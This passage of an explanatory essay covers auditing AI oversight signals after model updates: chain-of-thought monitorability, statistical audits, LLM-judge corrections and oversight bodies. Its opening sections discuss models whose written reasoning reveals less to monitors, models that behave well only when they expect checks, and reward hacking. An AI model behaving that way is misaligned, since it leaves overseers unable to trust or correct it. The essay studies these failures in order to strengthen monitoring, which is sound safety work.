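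Keeping written reasoning out of the reward function is also hard. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists several lapses at Anthropic. In the most recent, a technical error exposed about 8% of the written reasoning to the reward function while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its process after an earlier error of the same kind.

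Hiding the reasoning from graders removes only the most direct pressure on it. When developers catch misconduct in deployment, they may turn it into a new test and then improve the model's score on it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that this could keep selecting for models that behave well only when they expect to be checked. If OpenAI is right that Astra's reasoning was under no significant direct pressure, removing that pressure may not be enough, because Astra's control over its reasoning still increased during reinforcement learning.

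### What the reasoning can still reveal

In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read the reasoning still did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions, and they generally did better when the reasoning was longer. OpenAI has also seen no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning it needs for a task inside ordinary, unrelated text. If that is right, misconduct that requires a lot of reasoning should still leave traces for a monitor to find. The LessWrong commentary considers OpenAI's claim that Astra lacks this ability unjustified, and failing to find hidden reasoning is certainly weaker evidence than showing that a model can't produce it.

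Developers can also get more readable reasoning by using more computation. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, a smaller model that reasoned at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation this required a "monitorability tax". Asking the model follow-up questions and reading its reasoning about them also helped with monitoring.

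A stated plan to cheat is much stronger evidence of misconduct than a clean reasoning trace is of innocence. The table shows results for a hypothetical monitor that reads 1,000 runs, 20 of which involve misconduct. The monitor wrongly flags 1% of innocent runs both before and after a model update, but the updated model reveals less in its reasoning.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
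| Recall | 60% | 20% |
| Misconduct among flagged runs | 55% | 29% |
| Misconduct among unflagged runs | 0.8% | 1.6% |

Before anyone reads the reasoning, the chance of misconduct in a given run is 2%. A flag from the weakened monitor still raises it to 29%, which is enough to justify a closer look. The absence of a flag, which used to cut the chance by more than half, now lowers it only from 2% to 1.6%. Since much of Astra's decline came from very short or empty reasoning, it would be better to record such traces as missing evidence than as clean.

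## Checking a signal after a model update

Within a day of an update, the reviewer who flags short answers has thousands of new outputs but no verdicts (labels) on them. Verdicts take an expert's time, so the reviewer may look for a statistic of the outputs alone that would show whether the old rule still works.

### What unlabelled outputs can't show

In the reviewer's example, 240 of every 1,000 answers were short before and after the update, but the rule's precision fell from 67% to 17%. Measuring the lengths more finely would not have exposed the drop, because any number of the 240 short answers, from 0 to 240, could be bad. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose someone knows exactly how often each combination of features and label occurred before a shift, and exactly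 how often each feature value occurs after it. They can calculate an arbitrary rule's new accuracy only if they make an assumption about the shift that determines p(y given x), which here is the chance that an answer of a given length is bad.

A model update can change how any combination of surface features, such as vocabulary and formatting, relates to answer quality, so measuring more of them doesn't solve the problem. An answer's full content may be enough to determine whether it is correct, but judging it that way means labelling the answer.

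Covariate shift and label shift are the two standard assumptions that make the calculation possible. Write s for the share of short answers after the update and b for the share of bad ones. If the update was a covariate shift, short and long answers are each as likely to be bad as before, so

b = 0.667 × s + 0.053 × (1 − s)

If it was a label shift, 80% of bad answers and 10% of good ones are still short. Then s = 0.8 × b + 0.1 × (1 − b), which gives

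b = (s − 0.1) / 0.7

The table applies both formulas to two updates. In the first, only the bad answers become longer, so the number of short answers falls to 120. The second update is the original example.

| | Bad answers per 1,000, first update | Precision, first update | Bad answers per 1,000, second update | Precision, second update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate assuming covariate shift | 126 | 67% | 200 | 67% |
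| Estimate assuming label shift | 29 | 19% | 200 | 67% |
| True figures | 200 | 33% | 200 | 17% |

After the first update, a reviewer who assumed label shift would conclude that the model had almost stopped giving bad answers, but the disagreement between the two estimates might make the reviewer suspicious. After the second update, the two estimates agree with each other and with the old figures, but both are wrong about precision.

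Unlabelled data can sometimes refute an assumption. Under label shift, the share of short answers has to stay between 10% and 80%, so a share of 5% would rule out label shift, though a share within that range would not confirm it. The covariate-shift estimate also fails if the new model writes kinds of answers that the old one never wrote, because the old data contain no examples of them.

Whether either assumption is plausible depends on what causes what. *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023) associates label shift with cases in which the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. During an epidemic, more people have the disease, but each patient coughs about as much as before. In a model update, however, developers change the process that produces both the length of an answer and its quality, so answers of the same quality may be longer or shorter than before.

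More elaborate methods also need assumptions. Garg and colleagues' own method uses a classifier's confidence in its answers. If 20% of the classifier's old answers were wrong, the method finds the confidence level that 20% of those answers fell below. If 30% of the new answers fall below that level, it estimates an error rate of 30%. On ImageNet and other benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But those experiments changed the data and kept the classifier fixed, whereas updating a language model replaces the model that produces the confidence scores. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows the labels and a few features to shift together, but an update can change many features at once.

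Unlabelled statistics are still useful for deciding when to look more closely, as with the vocabulary distance between model versions.

### An audit with fresh labels

To audit a signal, the reviewer first records the exact model version, its standing instructions, the reasoning-effort setting and any length limit, since answer lengths can drift even when the version name stays the same. The audit should use the questions the signal will handle in practice. The reviewer can run the old and new versions on the same questions to learn whether the model or the questions caused a change.

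The next step is to draw two random samples, one of flagged outputs and one of unflagged. Answers that customers complained about can't replace these samples, because customers mostly complain about errors they can notice.

The reviewer then removes the flags, shuffles the answers and has experts judge them by a method that doesn't use the signal. For questions about drug interactions, a pharmacist could check each stated interaction against a reference work. Relying on the pharmacist's general impression would be riskier, because a pharmacist who finds short answers careless will mark more of them as bad, which makes the length rule look precise. Mixing in some answers from the old version helps distinguish a change in the model from a change in the experts' standards, which can rise over time, as they did among Chatbot Arena's voters.

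Finally, the reviewer calculates precision and recall. Let F be the share of all outputs that the rule flags, P the precision, and M the share of unflagged outputs that are bad. Then

recall = F × P / (F × P + (1 − F) × M)

Suppose the experts find 17 bad answers among 100 flagged ones and 42 among 200 unflagged ones. With F = 0.24, P = 0.17 and M = 0.21, recall is 0.041 / (0.041 + 0.160), or about 20%.

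Without the unflagged sample, the reviewer could miss a serious failure. For example, an update could raise the number of bad long answers from 40 to 340 per 1,000 but not change the short answers. Precision would stay at 67%, because 160 of the 240 flagged answers would still be bad, but recall would drop from 80% to 32%. The unflagged sample also gives the overall share of bad answers, which the reviewer needs to know that a precision of 17% is worse than picking at random.

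Measuring recall well takes many labels when unflagged errors are rare. Before the update, only one in 19 long answers was bad. A sample of 200 long answers would contain about 10 bad ones. The 95% interval for recall would then be about 72% to 91%, even if the reviewer knew the precision exactly.

### How many labels to collect

The number of labelled flags needed from each version depends mainly on how small a change the reviewer wants to detect. For two proportions p₁ and p₂, the standard approximation is

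n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. For a fall in precision from 67% to 57%,

n = 7.85 × (0.221 + 0.245) / 0.01 ≈ 366

| Fall in precision | Labelled flags per version |
|---|---|
| 67% to 17% | 12 |
| 67% to 47% | 93 |
| 67% to 57% | 366 |
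| 67% to 62% | 1,434 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many flags. A reviewer could detect a collapse like the one in the example in an afternoon, though the approximation is rough for samples as small as 12. At ten minutes an answer, a pharmacist would need 61 hours to check the 366 flags from one version, and obtaining that many flags would take about 1,525 outputs. If a much larger earlier audit had already measured the old version's precision almost exactly, about 180 flags from the new version would be enough.

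In a smaller audit with 100 flags per version, the test would miss a real fall from 67% to 57% about seven times in ten. The reviewer should therefore report the interval for the difference and not treat "no significant change" as evidence that the signal still works. The formula also assumes independent answers, so ten answers to the same question add less information than ten answers to different questions.

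### Adding machine labels to expert ones

A second language model can judge thousands of answers for little money, but its mistakes may all lean the same way. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, measures the lean on a small expert-labelled sample and subtracts it from the result on a large machine-labelled one:

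estimate = (machine average on the large sample) − (machine average − expert average on the small sample)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine judge reads 2,000 flagged answers and calls 50% of them bad. On a separate random sample of 200, experts call 114 answers bad (57%) and the machine calls 96 bad (48%). It has missed 24 of the experts' bad answers and wrongly condemned 6 good ones. The machine's rate is 9 points too low, so the estimated precision is 50% + 9%, or 59%. The 95% interval is

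59% ± 1.96 × √(var(machine − expert) / 200 + var(machine) / 2,000)

With variances of 0.142 and 0.25, this gives ±5.7 points, compared with ±6.9 from the 200 expert labels alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a refinement that gives the machine labels less weight when they are less informative. Here the best weight is about 0.64, which moves the estimate to 58% and narrows the interval to ±5.0 points. Reaching that precision with expert labels alone would take about 370 of them.

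According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a poor judge makes the method less efficient but not invalid. That holds only if the judge's verdicts are independent of the data used for the correction. If the reviewer rewrites the judge's instructions until its verdicts match the 200 expert labels, its errors will be smaller on those answers than on the rest. The sample the experts label must also be random and come from the same model version as the machine-labelled answers.

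*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the method to search results, where people judge individual documents but the score applies to a whole query. An audit of long answers could have the same mismatch if experts check individual claims.

There is a limit to how much expert work this can save. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show that machine labels can multiply the effective number of expert labels by at most

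1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the machine's verdicts and the experts'. If the judge agrees with experts no more often than the evaluated model is right, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the judge can at best halve the number of expert labels. High agreement does not guarantee even that. When 80% of answers are good, a judge that approves everything agrees with the experts 80% of the time and contributes nothing.

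The limit matters most when a new model may be better than its judge. The gain can be larger when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. Dorner and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier, and found that the possible gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one.

Dorner and colleagues also prove that a judge can rank models that are better than it in exactly the wrong order. This happens when the judge grades yes-or-no questions by its own answers, and the models get right everything the judge does, plus some questions it gets wrong. Each extra right answer then counts as a mistake, so an update that made a model more accurate would lower its score.

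The judge's error rates can therefore change with the model it evaluates. Fiedler (2026) tested what happens when evaluators ignore this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. One common correction, the Rogan–Gladen formula, is

true share = (machine's share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

where sensitivity is the true positive rate and specificity the true negative rate. With the reviewer's length rule as the judge, these are 0.8 and 0.9, and the formula becomes the label-shift calculation above. It can fail for the same reason, because it assumes that the old error rates still apply.

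Fiedler compared Google's Gemma 3 12B with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but when the estimates were corrected using one set of error rates for both models, it appeared 33.0 points behind with one judge and 21.8 points behind with another. Both 95% intervals excluded zero. The uncorrected estimates were closer but still wrong, with Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points behind.

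The formula's denominator explains much of the error. For the first judge, it was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's, and a judge that guesses would have a denominator of zero. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at 13 to 15 points.

Fiedler advises publishing each model's denominator with its uncertainty, and drawing a weaker conclusion when the denominators are low or far apart. Similar denominators don't guarantee an accurate comparison. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied and their denominators did not differ significantly, but the shared correction still put Gemma 5.7 to 8.9 points behind.

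Developers also update judge models. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warned that when the judge model changes, its absolute scores are likely to fluctuate more than its choices between two answers. The reviewer can test a new judge on stored answers that experts have already labelled. If the evaluated model changes, experts have to label new outputs, because the existing labels describe the old model's outputs.

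*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that correcting a judge for a known bias, such as a preference for long answers, can make it worse. On a set of machine-written summaries, people also gave longer ones higher scores, and correcting for length reduced the judge's success at picking out the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. The test covered only 20 articles, though a second dataset also showed a smaller loss. The correction helped where people didn't share the judge's preference, so human verdicts are still needed to decide whether to apply it.

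### Recalibrating, combining signals or checking outcomes

Repeating the audit and setting a new threshold at each release doesn't require anyone to know why the signal changed, because the new labels reflect the combined effect of training, user complaints and accident. But reading 366 flagged and 200 unflagged answers would take the pharmacist about 94 hours per release, and the old rule would stay in use meanwhile. There may also be no threshold that works, or none that keeps working if someone is optimising against the rule.

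A second signal can reveal a failure before anyone labels an answer. Suppose the reviewer adds a rule that flags 80% of bad answers and 10% of good ones, as the length rule did before the update, and that the two rules make their mistakes independently. The update then ruins the length rule, as in the original example, but does not affect the second rule.

| Per 1,000 answers | Before the update | After the update |
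|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the length rule | 240 | 240 |
| Flagged by the second rule | 240 | 240 |
| Flagged by both | 136 | 52 |
| Flagged by exactly one | 208 | 376 |
| Precision when both flag | 94% | 62% |
| Recall when both flag | 64% | 16% |

Neither rule's count changes, but the number of answers the two rules disagree on rises from 208 to 376. This increase is a good reason to start an audit, although the counts don't show which rule has failed. If both rules had failed together, the disagreement might not have risen.

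The benefit of combining rules depends on how independent they are, and the failed legal diagnostic wasn't independent of the reward. *Better Call Reward* concludes that a diagnostic and a reward should be structurally independent, meaning that they shouldn't share features. This is only a minimum requirement, because separate features can still change together when a developer retrains a model. Combining two rules also lowers recall if both must flag an answer, and causes more false alarms if one is enough.

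Checking outcomes avoids much of this trouble. A reviewer can run a program, recompute a sum or look up a citation, and a change in the model's writing style makes little difference to the result. *Better Call Reward* recommends verifying citations against a database of real cases, because every case name that the researchers extracted from the trained model's answers on one test set passed a check of its form. The experiment's only measures of whether answers were right also came from an answer key. The correlation between the reward and correctness according to that key ended at −0.02, when it should be close to 1 for a healthy reward.

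Many tasks have no outcome that a program can check, and some outcomes arrive too late to help. Even a successful check may cover only part of what matters. For example, a cited case can be real but not support the argument. An outcome check is therefore also a proxy, and people can optimise for it, as Volkswagen's engineers did with emissions tests. The tests measured actual exhaust, but the cars' software detected when a test was under way and changed how the engine ran.

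*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that diagnostics can become less reliable when developers use them to adjust training or decide when to stop it, an example of Goodhart's law. It also describes correcting one feature after another, such as length and then formatting, as unsustainable.

This objection is correct, but some proxies are better than others because satisfying them takes more of the real work. Anyone can pad an answer to 100 words without improving it, whereas getting a program to pass a wide range of unseen tests usually requires solving most of the problem. How people use the result also matters. An audit that only measures a rule puts little pressure on the model, but the pressure returns if the developer trains on the experts' verdicts or releases whichever version scores best. Keeping audit labels out of training protects them, just as keeping written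 reasoning from graders protects the reasoning.

Outcome checks therefore seem best where they exist, with random audits for everything else. A surface signal can still help reviewers decide which answers to read first, as long as they also read some chosen at random.

### Oversight bodies that test their own measures

A single reviewer can decide to repeat an audit, but regulators and standards bodies often write a measure into their rules and keep it there. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, by Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco (Issues in Science and Technology, summer 2026), proposes oversight bodies whose main job is to check whether existing measures still work.

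The Hubble Space Telescope is a cautionary example. NASA launched it in 1990 with a mirror whose shape was wrong by about two microns. Instruments had confirmed the shape before launch, but they were badly calibrated, and there was no effective independent cross-check.

Gasser and colleagues want such bodies to check regularly whether each measure still correlates with the ability or risk it stands for. Several evaluators with different incentives would take part. The bodies would publish separate measures of properties such as safety and fairness, because a single combined score can hide a loss in one behind a gain in another. Each evaluation framework would expire unless someone revalidated it. Before replacing a failed measure, the body would investigate what the failure shows about developers' incentives.

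The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on AI-enabled medical devices calls for a plan that specifies in advance which changes a system may undergo and how to validate them. A reviewer could similarly decide on the audit's size and method before the next model arrives. But a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which Gasser and colleagues cite, found that monitoring after deployment remains less developed than testing before it.

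Gasser and colleagues list several warning signs, including sudden near-perfect scores, shrinking differences between the best systems, and benchmark gains without matching gains in real use. The first two are easy to monitor, but neither would have appeared in the reviewer's example, where the number of flags stayed the same. Detecting the third requires data on real outcomes, so an oversight body would have to repeat the reviewer's labelling work for every measure it supervises. Gasser and colleagues don't specify which institutions should do this work, and they acknowledge that existing ones can't yet do it.

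They also assume that measures inevitably decay under enough pressure, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. In Karwowski and colleagues' artificial worlds, more optimisation eventually reduced the true reward in only about a fifth of experiments. A model with fixed parameters also doesn't learn from a test while taking it, although the essay suggests that AI models do. Most of the adaptation happens when developers train the next version. A sunset clause tied to a calendar date could therefore leave a broken measure in force for months after an update. Tying the clause to each model release would require a check when the measure is most likely to have changed.
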